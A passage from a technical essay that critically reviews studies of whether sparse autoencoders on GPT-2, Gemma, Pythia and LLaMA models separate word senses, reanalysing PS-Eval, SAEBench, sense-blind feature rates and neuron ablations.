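Language models read text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Minegishi and colleagues kept only the pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small, so that each use of the word has one vector. They also added a short phrase after each sentence, so "The space between his teeth" became "The space between his teeth. The space means". They then compared the SAE's features on "space" in the added phrase.

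The repetition is useful because GPT-2 computes each vector from the current token and the ones before it. At the first "space" in this example, the only earlier word is "The", which doesn't indicate the sense. The second "space" comes after the whole sentence, so its vector is computed with all of that context. The words immediately around the second "space" are also the same for every sentence, which removes some differences unrelated to meaning.

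However, the added phrase suits nouns better than verbs, and 41% of the pairs in WiC's test set are about verbs. After "This will save you a lot of time", the added phrase is "The save means", where "save" looks like a noun, perhaps a goalkeeper's save. The phrase could therefore obscure the word's meaning in the original sentence.

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that share a top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. Since there are 556 pairs of each kind, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. If the top feature is unrelated to meaning, both kinds of pair will share it equally often, and accuracy will be 0.5.

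### Three words under the logit lens

A change in the top feature could reflect something other than a change in meaning, so Minegishi and colleagues examined some of the features with the logit lens. They multiplied the top feature's direction by the matrix that GPT-2 uses at its last layer to score possible next tokens, then listed the highest-scoring tokens.

Minegishi and colleagues' best example is "space". For astronauts walking in outer space, the first five tokens are "flight", "plane", "shuttle", "gravity" and "craft". For the space between someone's teeth, they are "Layout", "occupied", "spaces", "vacated" and "space". The lists fit the two senses well, although "shuttle" is also sixth on the second list. Given both lists without the sentences, GPT-4 answered that the meanings were different, but it described the first as a vehicle for travelling in outer space rather than outer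 space itself.

Their other two examples are less convincing. The "save" sentence is about keeping family photographs in a drawer, but they connect the second list with saving data because it includes "Cache". Most of the other tokens on that list, such as "eLL" and "Marcos", have no obvious connection to either sense. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the list begins "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". These look like endings for "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon", "Ballantine" and "ballpark", so the feature seems to be about how a word starting with "ball" might continue. Minegishi and colleagues instead take "park" as a sign of a social gathering.

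The same explanation may partly apply to the "space" lists, since "flight", "plane" and "craft" complete "spaceflight", "spaceplane" and "spacecraft". The logit lens scores next tokens, so it produces continuations as well as related words, and for "space" the continuations happen to show the sense.

The logit lens also leaves out what later layers do with a feature, and Minegishi and colleagues took most of their vectors from layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Changing the feature's activation would be a stronger test of whether the model uses it.

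### How often the top feature changes

The clearest scores are for an existing public SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Minegishi and colleagues report a recall of 0.94, a specificity of 0.38 and an accuracy of 0.66. With 556 pairs of each kind, these scores correspond to roughly the following counts.

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | 523 | 345 |
| Different top features | 33 | 211 |

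The top feature is clearly related to meaning. The two sentences share a top feature in 94% of the same-meaning pairs but only 62% of the different-meaning pairs. The label is "different" for 86% of the pairs whose top feature changes (211 of 244), but "same" for only 60% of the pairs whose top feature stays the same (523 of 868).

But in most pairs with different meanings, the top feature does not change. We would expect it to change if the strongest feature usually represented the sense. Many of these shared features may represent the word form, while a weaker feature for the sense goes undetected, as in code A of the earlier example.

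The score of 0.66 also needs to be compared with the scores of simpler methods. On the full WiC test set, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados compared BERT-large's vectors for the shared word and answered "same" if their cosine was above a cut-off. This method was right 65.5% of the time. A method that compared the average of the static word vectors in each sentence was right 58.7% of the time. This second method does not single out the sense of the shared word, so part of the task can be solved by measuring whether the two sentences are about similar things. An SAE feature for a topic could raise the score in the same way.

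These comparisons are loose, because PS-Eval uses a selection of WiC's pairs and adds its own phrase. But they suggest that the top feature of a GPT-2 SAE does about as well as comparing whole BERT vectors, and that both do much worse than people, who achieve 80%. To find out how much of this gap is due to the SAE, one would have to apply a cosine cut-off to GPT-2's own vectors for the same 1,112 pairs.

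### Near chance on Gemma and Pythia

Two other public SAEs did much worse. The SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored an accuracy of 0.52, and the one for Pythia-70M, a small model built for research, scored 0.51. Random guessing on 1,112 independent pairs would score between about 0.47 and 0.53 95% of the time, so neither result is clearly better than chance. On Gemma, the top feature was the same in 74% of same-meaning pairs and 70% of different-meaning pairs. On Pythia, the figures were 72% and 68%.

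Despite this result, Gemma may still tell the senses apart, and its SAE may even have features for them. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that SAE settings need separate tuning for each model. The SAEs also differed in more than the model they were trained on. The GPT-2 SAE was for layer 4, and the Gemma SAE was for layer 20 of 26. That late in the network, a vector may carry more information about the next word than about the current one, and the word after "The space" need not depend much on the sense. The Pythia SAE's file name suggests that it was trained on the output of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, rather than on the full vector.

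The results show that we can't assume the pattern found in GPT-2 holds elsewhere. For an SAE for Gemma-2-2B at that layer, knowing whether the top feature changes between two uses of a word tells you almost nothing about whether the meaning has changed.

### Larger dictionaries

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small, with five dictionary sizes. A dictionary's expansion ratio is its number of features per dimension of GPT-2's vectors.

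| Expansion ratio | Features | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.600 | 0.498 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.633 | 0.620 |
| 32 | 24,576 | 0.659 | 0.637 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 0.667 | 0.655 |
| 128 | 98,304 | 0.658 | 0.669 |

Scores generally rise with dictionary size, especially among the smaller dictionaries. This fits the argument that an SAE needs room for a separate feature for each sense of a word, but the number of active features could also explain it. All the SAEs had the same sparsity penalty, which can produce a different number of active features in a larger dictionary.

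Minegishi and colleagues conclude that accuracy levels off at a ratio of about 64, but the evidence is weak. At layer 4, accuracy at ratios 64 and 128 differs by less than one percentage point, or about 10 pairs. At layer 6, accuracy was still rising at 128. The smallest dictionary at layer 6 also scored no better than chance, even though the smallest at layer 4 scored 0.60. That could be a real difference between layers or the result of a bad training run.

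### Always answering "same"

Minegishi and colleagues also compare activation functions, which decide which features are active. They rank ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK third by F1, and argue that functions designed to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity do not necessarily find better features for meaning. F1 combines precision and recall, and precision here is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning.

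F1 gives no direct credit for separating different meanings. Suppose that an SAE's top feature never changed between the two sentences of a pair. It would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.667

even though it had not separated a single pair of senses. Its accuracy would be 0.5.

The appendix lists precision and recall for each function, which is enough to work out accuracy. There are equally many same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, so if precision is P and recall is R, the share of different-meaning pairs with the same top feature is R(1 − P)/P. Specificity is one minus that share, and accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way for layer 4. "STE" stands for straight-through estimator, a technique for training JumpReLU's thresholds, and the number after it is the starting threshold.

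| Function | Precision | Recall | F1 | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.659 | 0.903 | 0.762 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| TopK, K = 384 | 0.694 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| TopK, K = 192 | 0.522 | 0.754 | 0.617 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| TopK, K = 96 | 0.525 | 0.881 | 0.649 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU-STE, 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.995 | 0.667 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU-STE, 0.0001 | 0.496 | 0.980 | 0.659 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
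| Always "same" | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

ReLU comes first on both F1 and accuracy. JumpReLU-STE has an F1 of 0.667, but its top feature was the same in more than 99% of the pairs, whether or not the meaning changed, so its results are almost identical to always answering "same". TopK with K = 384 has a slightly lower F1 but an accuracy 17 points higher, so JumpReLU's second place depends on using F1, at least for the STE version covered by these figures.

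The appendix defines a fairer measure, the average of the usual F1 and a second F1 calculated for the different-meaning pairs. On that measure, ReLU would score about 0.71, TopK with K = 384 about 0.67, and JumpReLU-STE with a threshold of 0.001 about 0.34.

The JumpReLU result has at least two possible explanations. The SAE may have learned a strong feature for each word form, or one feature may be the strongest on almost every word. PS-Eval gives both cases the same score, because the two sentences in a pair always contain the same word.

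TopK's second place is also uncertain. At layer 6, the same calculation gives accuracies between 0.52 and 0.53 for all three TopK SAEs, compared with 0.71 for ReLU. So the figures show at most that ReLU did best among these SAEs.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. ReLU's precision and recall at layer 4 imply an accuracy of 0.72, but the comparison of dictionary sizes gives 0.659 for what appears to be the same SAE. At layer 6, the precision and recall for one JumpReLU setting would require 101% of the different-meaning pairs to share a top feature. Averaging over several training runs could explain small mismatches, but a gap of six points probably has another cause. One appendix caption also contradicts the main text by describing JumpReLU as better than the other two functions. Small differences between these SAEs are therefore not very reliable.

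### Hundreds of active features

The SAEs in this comparison also differ greatly in sparsity. On average, the ReLU SAE had 531 active features per vector, and the two JumpReLU-STE SAEs had 729 and 831. GPT-2 small's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so these codes are hardly sparse. The differences in results may be due as much to the number of active features as to the activation functions.

SAEs usually use far fewer active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, recommends training them with 20 to 200. Only the TopK SAEs with K = 192 and K = 96 fall within that range, and their accuracies at layer 4 were 0.53 and 0.54. The low limit may have forced these SAEs to drop the sense, as in the earlier example, but two SAEs with the same activation function are too few to establish this.

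Using only the top feature also discards more information when 531 features are active. If the two strongest features have activations of 5.1 and 5.0 in one sentence and 5.0 and 5.1 in the next, PS-Eval counts the top feature as changed, even though the codes are nearly identical.

### Training on the test's own text

By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs on GPT-2's vectors for sentences from WiC, the dataset also used for the test. WiC has 7,466 pairs, and so at most about 15,000 sentences, most of them short. Training ran for 200,000 steps with batches of 8,192, or about 1.6 billion vectors if each item in a batch is one vector. In that case, the SAEs must have been trained on the same sentences thousands of times.

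The SAE was trained without sense labels, so it could not have memorised the answers. But its 24,576 features outnumbered the sentences, and many of them could have been specific to particular sentences or phrases. Such features might separate two meanings in the test without identifying either meaning in new text.

Minegishi and colleagues checked the effect of training on WiC by also training SAEs on RedPajama, a large collection of general text. The RedPajama SAEs had higher recall at all three dictionary sizes tested, while the WiC SAEs had higher precision, as one would expect if training on WiC made the features more specific to particular contexts. The public GPT-2 SAE, which they did not train, was about as accurate as their best SAEs in the comparison of dictionary sizes. The overall result for GPT-2 therefore doesn't seem to depend on training on WiC, though some of the comparisons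 between SAEs might.

### Specificity, layers and attention

Specificity has the opposite weakness to F1. An SAE that chose its top feature at random would almost never choose the same one twice, so its specificity would be nearly 1. Minegishi and colleagues warn against relying on specificity alone for this reason, and put the chance of a match at about 1 in 300 million for 24,576 features. For two independent random choices the chance would be 1 in 24,576, but specificity would still be nearly 1. The random SAE's recall would be close to zero and its accuracy would be 0.5.

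Even so, two of their main conclusions depend on specificity. They found that specificity rises from about layer 6 onwards, and concluded that GPT-2 separates word meanings in its deeper layers. But specificity would also rise if deeper vectors varied more from sentence to sentence, because the top feature would then change more often whether or not the word's meaning did.

The appendix has figures for checking this at layers 4 and 6. From layer 4 to layer 6, the ReLU SAE's specificity rises from 0.53 to 0.61, but its recall falls from 0.90 to 0.81, so its accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.71. In the comparison of dictionary sizes, layer 6 is less accurate than layer 4 at every ratio except 128. These figures show no clear improvement in separating senses from layer 4 to layer 6, but they don't rule out an improvement in later layers.

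The second conclusion is that attention helps to distinguish the meanings of a word. Minegishi and colleagues trained separate SAEs at layer 4 on the output of attention, on the output of the feed-forward network that follows it, and on the full vector. The attention SAE had much higher specificity than the other two, but a lower F1. These two results together mean that its recall must also have been lower. With equal numbers of each kind of pair,

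F1 = 2R / (1 + R + S)

where R is recall and S is the share of different-meaning pairs with the same top feature. Higher specificity means a smaller S, which raises F1 unless R falls. The attention SAE's top feature therefore changed more often in both kinds of pair, and its specificity alone can't show that it followed meaning more closely.

Attention almost certainly helps GPT-2 tell senses apart, since no other part of the network moves information from one token to another. Without it, the information that the sentence was about astronauts could not reach the ambiguous word. But this follows from the network's design, and the specificity scores add little evidence for it.

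### Comparing whole codes

Minegishi and colleagues recognise that relying on the top feature is a limitation, because that feature does not always match the intended meaning and may reflect something unrelated. They suggest that future versions of the benchmark should compare the distribution of all the features instead.

Another experiment in the same paper partly addresses this. For each different-meaning pair, the researchers calculated the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between GPT-2's two vectors and between the SAE's two lists of activations. The distances were small for GPT-2's vectors and larger for the SAE's activations. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 "struggles to differentiate" the meanings and that the SAE disentangles them.

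That conclusion requires the same measurement for same-meaning pairs, which the paper does not report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average distance between GPT-2's vectors was 0.02 for different meanings and 0.01 for the same meaning, while the SAE's averages were 0.60 and 0.58. The SAE's distances would be far larger, but they might be much less useful for telling the two kinds of pair apart. An SAE with a separate feature for every sentence would have the largest possible distances but no sense features. The SAE also can't add information that GPT-2's vectors lack.

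A better test would measure how often a randomly chosen different-meaning pair is farther apart than a randomly chosen same-meaning pair. A measure with no relation to meaning would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The same score can be computed for GPT-2's vectors, for all of the SAE's activations together and for the top feature alone. If ties count as half, the top feature's score equals its PS-Eval accuracy, which is 0.66 for the public GPT-2 SAE. If all the activations together scored much higher than the top feature, the sense information would be in features that PS-Eval doesn't use. If they scored about the same, the low specificity would be a more serious problem for SAEs.

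Later work has begun to compare distributions, but on other tasks. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares how activations are distributed for different concepts in SAEs and in the original models. The concepts come from parts of speech, news topics, emotions, types of encyclopedia entry and named entities, but not word senses. Mencattini and colleagues cite PS-Eval without rerunning it, and there seems to be no independent replication.

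### What SAEBench measures instead

Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench is the standard suite for comparing SAEs. They applied its eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The measures include how well an SAE reconstructs the model's vectors, how well a language model can describe its features, and how much absorption it shows on first letters, but none of the eight tests word senses.

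Sparse probing, one of the measures, could be adapted to word senses. It finds the few features whose average activation differs most between examples with and without a labelled concept, then trains a simple classifier on those features alone. The strictest version uses only one feature. *PolySAE* (2026) lists datasets covering professions, news topics, languages, programming languages and product reviews. With uses of "space" labelled by sense instead, sparse probing would be much like the single-entry test suggested above for Berend's dictionary, and could find a sense feature that is never the strongest. WiC is too small for this, since even its training set has only about four pairs per word, but a sense-labelled corpus such as SemCor would have enough examples for common words.

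Two of SAEBench's results seem to conflict with PS-Eval. The first is that Karvonen and colleagues found ReLU SAEs to be worse than other designs on five of the eight measures. But among the SAEs with about 65,000 features, ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active features did best at sparse probing with a single feature. PS-Eval also depends on a single feature, and its ReLU SAE had 531 active features, so the two results may agree on this narrow point, although the models and tasks are different.

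The second apparent conflict is about dictionary size. PS-Eval accuracy generally rose with more features, but in SAEBench, larger dictionaries usually did worse on absorption and on removing an unwanted concept by switching off a fixed number of features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes this decline. Splitting could help on PS-Eval by giving two senses separate features, but it would make a concept harder to remove, because more features would represent parts of it. The exception in SAEBench was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features together by training nested dictionaries of different sizes. It generally kept or improved its scores for separating concepts as the dictionary grew.

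SAEBench has its own problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's current measures, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. On two of the measures, scores could fall as an SAE received more training. The newer version of sparse probing was the most reliable, but it too was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each, the variant that scored best on several measures was different for every seed.

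PS-Eval was not part of the audit, but the same checks would suit it. Its 1,112 pairs are fixed, so testing the same SAE twice should give the same score, and chance variation comes mainly from the training run. Minegishi and colleagues used three seeds for part of their comparison of activation functions. Doing the same for layers and dictionary sizes would show which one- or two-point differences are real. Chanin also tested measures on artificial vectors built from known features. For PS-Eval, such vectors could combine a word-form part and a sense part of adjustable lengths, which would show how strong the sense part must be before the top feature changes with the sense.

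## A controlled comparison of shared spelling and shared meaning

PS-Eval can't show whether an unchanged top feature represents a word's spelling or its meaning, because both sentences in a pair contain the same word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) also compares sentences that use different words for the same meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa mainly studied neurons, and SAE features only briefly. Researchers often explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons has to store several concepts in the same neurons. On that view, a neuron that fires on both senses of "bank" stores two unrelated concepts. They suspected that many such neurons respond to the word "bank" itself.

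### Four kinds of sentence pair

Their design independently varies whether two sentences share a word and whether they share a meaning. Each letter in this table stands for the average overlap in neuron activations for one kind of pair, and the examples are illustrative.

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | B: "plant" (factory) twice | W: "plant" (factory) and "plant" (greenery) |
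| Different words | M: "plant" and "works" (both factories) | N: "plant" (factory) and "tie" (neckwear) |

The sentences come from SemCor, the hand-labelled collection that Berend used for his sense associations. Ait Hou and Hwa selected 156 nouns and 251 verbs, each with two senses that are far apart in WordNet's hierarchy. They left out 31 common verbs, such as "take" and "get", whose listed senses often differ more in grammar than in meaning. But WordNet divides its verbs among many small hierarchies, so two verb senses can be far apart there even if a speaker would call them related.

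Each sense had between 5 and 15 sentences, averaging about 10. Pairs of type M also require a WordNet synonym that occurs in SemCor, and only 251 of the 407 words had one. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations of the feed-forward neurons in every layer at the target word. They measured overlap mainly by cosine, and two other measures gave the same ranking of the four kinds of pair.

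### The lexical ratio

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the comparison in one number, the lexical contribution ratio:

R = (W − M) / (B − N)

The ratio is positive if a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model tested, W averaged 0.117 and M averaged 0.076 across layers. The difference is 0.041, so the reported ratio of 0.45 implies that B − N was about 0.091.

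If a shared word adds f to the overlap of an unrelated pair and a shared meaning adds m, then W − M equals f − m and B − N equals f + m. Spelling's share of the added overlap is therefore (1 + R)/2, rather than the ratio R itself. For LLaMA-2-70B, f ≈ 0.066 and m ≈ 0.025, so spelling contributes about 73% of the total. A ratio of zero would mean that spelling and meaning contribute equally.

A shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The ratio generally falls with depth. In GPT-2 small, it drops from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last, so spelling's share falls from 87% to about 65%. But in ELECTRA, a model of about BERT's size, the ratio falls to 0.25 halfway through and then rises to 0.54.

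SemCor's texts date from the 1960s, so Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the test with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences. A shared word again produced more overlap at every layer of the three models they tried. GPT-2's ratios fell from 0.98 to only 0.57, almost twice the earlier figure of 0.29, though they describe the new ratios as closely matching the earlier ones. A shared word seems to reliably produce more overlap, but how much more depends on the words and texts.

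Imperfect synonyms could also inflate the ratio by lowering M. "Plant" and "works" differ in tone and in the phrases they appear in, and some of the sentences chosen for a synonym might use it in another sense. An alternative ratio that doesn't use synonyms, (W − N) / (B − N), changed similarly across the layers, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

This result suggests that, in a sparse dictionary, an occurrence of "tie" has a large component for the word and a smaller one for its sense. The evidence is indirect because the SAEs in this study decompose the full vector that each layer passes on, not the feed-forward neurons.

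### Spelling before the first layer

Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the spelling effect doesn't come merely from the model's input. To test this, they calculated the same ratio for the embeddings that each model starts with. Every "tie" has the same embedding, so B and W both equal 1, and the ratio falls below 1 only because synonyms have more similar embeddings than unrelated words do. They report baselines of 0.71 to 0.88, though the highest in their detailed results is 0.89.

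| Model | Input embeddings | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| BERT-base | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

The ratio exceeds the baseline only at the first layer, and only in models that read from left to right. In GPT-2, the ratio is 0.02 above the baseline at the first layer and falls to 0.63 at the second. In BERT and ELECTRA, it is below the baseline from the first layer. Cosines between embeddings and cosines between neurons are not strictly comparable, so a gap of 0.02 could come from how the feed-forward network transforms its input.

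These figures fit a simpler account, in which the embedding supplies the word's identity and later layers gradually add context. The baseline does not support the claim that the model amplifies the spelling effect, except perhaps at the first layer. The finding that spelling contributes more than meaning holds under either account.

### Sense-blind features

For the SAE test, Ait Hou and Hwa used public SAEs for GPT-2 small with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. They counted a feature as active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of the two senses. To compare the senses, they used Cohen's d:

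d = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

Here, d is the difference between a feature's average activations for senses A and B, divided by σ, the typical spread within each sense. If the averages are 4 and 5 and the spread is 2, d is 0.5. A feature counted as sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its d was below 0.5.

| Layer | Active features per word, 32k | Sense-blind, 32k | Sense-blind, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|
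| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

With SAEs for Pythia-410M, the share was between 19% and 36%. The paper's abstract reports the overall range as 18–36%. These are percentages of the features active for an ambiguous word, not of all features in the dictionary.

The larger dictionary had a higher sense-blind share at four of the five layers, so having four times as many features clearly did not help. In PS-Eval, accuracy generally rose with dictionary size, but mostly among dictionaries smaller than these two. The two tests also measure different things, since a larger dictionary could add features for senses, and so change the top feature more often, without removing the features that respond to the whole word.

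Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that SAEs "do *not* resolve the lexical confound". The share of sense-blind features is weak evidence for that, because a word-form feature can coexist with sense features. Code A in the earlier example separates the senses of "tie" perfectly, even though one of its three features for the word is sense-blind, and that share (33%) is within the range they found. Testing whether an SAE separates the senses requires checking whether any of the other active features does so reliably.

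The remaining 64% to 82% of features may not all separate the senses. A feature with a d of 0.6 is not sense-blind by this definition, but its activations for the two senses still overlap heavily.

The small samples also make it harder to tell which features are sense-blind. Suppose a feature's activations follow a bell curve with the same true average for both senses. Its measured d would still exceed 0.5 about 28% of the time with 10 sentences per sense, and about 45% of the time with 5. A feature with a true d of 1 would look sense-blind about 13% of the time with 10 sentences per sense. These errors work in opposite directions, so the true share could be higher or lower than the reported one. SAE activations include many zeros and don't follow a bell curve, but the uncertainty should be similar.

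The test also lacks the control that makes the neuron comparison convincing. Ait Hou and Hwa tested neurons on all four kinds of pair, but they define a sense-blind feature using only sentences with the same word. A feature that responds to nouns, or to words near the start of a sentence, can be sense-blind without being related to spelling.

### Feature 5132

Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is feature 5132 of the smaller SAE at layer 8. This SAE is one of a set that Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists as OpenAI's 2024 release for GPT-2 small. They report that the feature is sense-blind for 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatically generated label describes it as a feature for intensifying adjectives and adverbs about sound or scale. They rightly reject that label as too narrow, then conclude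 that the feature encodes lexical form.

But a feature that encodes the form of "church" should fire on "church" and not on "dance". A feature that fires on nearly half of all inputs can hardly identify any word. It does not distinguish the senses of "cell" because it misses most differences between words.

Features this active, called dense features, are common, and researchers have linked many of them to other properties of text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Some tracked a token's distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others were related to parts of speech, the first letter of the next token or the uncertainty of the model's prediction for that token.

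To test whether dense features are an accident of training, Sun and colleagues removed the dense features' directions from the model's vectors and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features seem to reflect something in the vectors themselves.

Position in the text is one plausible explanation for feature 5132. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the two densest features in SAEs for GPT-2 small both depend on position. One is more active later in the text and fires about 40% of the time, and the other is more active earlier and fires about 35% of the time. Plotting the activation of feature 5132 against position would show whether it also depends on position.

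Dense features can also distort the overall rate. At layer 8, the smaller SAE had an average of 2.7 sense-blind features per word. Feature 5132 alone contributed 232/407, or about 0.57 per word, roughly a fifth of that average. A few more like it could account for most of the sense-blind features at that layer. Recalculating the rates without features that fire on more than 10% of tokens would give a better estimate of how many features respond to a particular word.

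### What the neurons show

Ait Hou and Hwa provide much more evidence about neurons. They called a neuron sense-selective if its d was above 2, and sense-blind if its d was below 0.5 and its activation was above the median. At every layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective. Some of those may have passed the threshold by chance. With 5 sentences per sense, about 1.3% of neurons with no real difference between senses would pass, but with 10 sentences only about 0.03% would.

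They then trained simple classifiers to predict a word's sense from each group of neurons. The classifiers were 91.1% accurate with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons. Classifiers could identify the word itself about 85% of the time from any group, so the selective neurons contained information about both word and sense.

The gap between 91.1% and 41.9% probably exaggerates the difference between selective and sense-blind neurons. Guessing between two equally common senses would score 50%, so the sense-blind neurons did worse than guessing. A score below chance can occur when the test holds out one sentence at a time. If two senses have almost the same average activation, holding out a sentence with a high activation lowers its own sense's average, which makes the classifier more likely to assign the sentence to the other sense. If that happened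 here, it would also suggest that the researchers chose and tested the neurons on the same sentences, which would raise the selective group's score.

A second test, on the 20 nouns from Wikipedia, gave a much smaller gap between selective and sense-blind neurons. In GPT-2, the quarter of neurons that best separated the senses gave an accuracy of 89.8%, only 1.5 points above the 88.3% for all neurons. Sense-blind neurons gave 83.6%. In Pythia-1B, the selective and sense-blind groups scored 89.3% and 84.6%. So neurons that look sense-blind individually can together contain a good deal of information about senses, as weak coordinates could in Berend's dictionary.

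Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether GPT-2 uses these neurons. For 53 words, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons at the target word with their average values. They then measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well.

| Neurons replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
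| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons for sense B clearly made sense-B sentences harder to predict and had little effect on the others. The result for sense A is less convincing, because replacing random neurons changed the perplexity of sense-A sentences slightly more than replacing the sense-A neurons did, though in the opposite direction. The paper claims that selective neurons are 6.6 times as specific as blind ones, but this figure is an average over the two senses. For sense A alone, it is about 2.8.

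Another measurement supports the causal claim. GPT-2 assigned higher probability to words that fit the correct sense, such as "loan" after the financial "bank", 73% of the time. Replacing selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while replacing blind ones lowered it by less than 1. The difference between the groups seems to shrink in larger models. Replacing selective neurons changed the output distribution 3 to 5 times as much as replacing the other groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 and 13 billion.

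Ait Hou and Hwa also tried using selectivity to edit a model. They changed its prediction for one sense of a word with ROME, a method that rewrites some of the model's weights, and scored how well the edit left the other sense unchanged. Restricting the edit to selective neurons raised this score from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.002).

Finally, they looked for directions that represent spelling across many words. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activations of a synonym from those of the word, then found the main directions among the differences. Removing 20 of these directions, fewer than 1% of the dimensions, lowered the lexical ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2, and removing 50 made it negative.

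If the same 62 words were used both to find the directions and to test their removal, much of this result was inevitable, because 50 directions can describe most of what distinguishes 62 words from their synonyms, however many the whole vocabulary needs. The result with 20 directions is more informative, but to show that spelling in general occupies so few dimensions, one would have to remove the directions and then test other words.

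### Better separation than neurons, but of other concepts

Fereidouni and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs when they compared them with the original models, Gemma-2-2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. In one test, they listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech and measured how many units appeared in all four lists. The overlap was about 38% for Gemma's own neurons and about 18% for the features of a 16,000-feature SAE.

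Their main score takes account of how strongly a unit fires for each concept, not just whether it fires. Let fᵢ be the distribution of a unit's activations for concept i, and let g be the average of the distributions for all k concepts. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = H(g) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)

The JSD is zero if the unit responds in the same way to every concept, and log₂ k if the distributions don't overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues took the square root of JSD/log₂ k, which lies between 0 and 1, and averaged it over all the units.

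| Concepts | Gemma's neurons | SAE, 16k features | SAE, 65k features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

SAE features scored higher for every set of concepts, and the larger dictionary scored higher than the smaller one. Part of the advantage may come from the score itself, because a unit active for only one concept automatically scores 1. A feature that rarely fires may meet that condition by chance, while ordinary neurons are active on nearly every input. Sparser SAEs of the same width also scored higher, which could reflect better features or just fewer activations.

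These results and the sense-blind rates can both be right because they concern different concepts. A feature that fires on the noun "bank", whether it means a river bank or a financial institution, would separate nouns from verbs perfectly and score 1 in the test on parts of speech, but it would be completely sense-blind. The reference points differ too. Fereidouni and colleagues showed that SAE features separate concepts better than neurons do, but a feature can do that and still combine the senses of a word.

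### Changing features instead of watching them

The fourth condition for recovering word senses was that the model uses the entry. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature's activations can't establish this on their own, and that one has to change the feature and measure the effect on the model. No published experiment seems to have done this for SAE features specific to a word's senses. The ablation results for "bank" and other words concern neurons, which may not correspond to any SAE feature.

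The closest experiments involve other concepts. After measuring separability, Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from Gemma's predictions without affecting the rest. They multiplied each activation by 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that an activation of that size came from the target concept. Their score was the loss of accuracy on the target minus the average loss on the other concepts. For named entities, the score was 0.507 with the 65,000-feature SAE and 0.079 with Gemma's neurons. For parts of speech, the two scores were closer, at 0.302 and 0.224.

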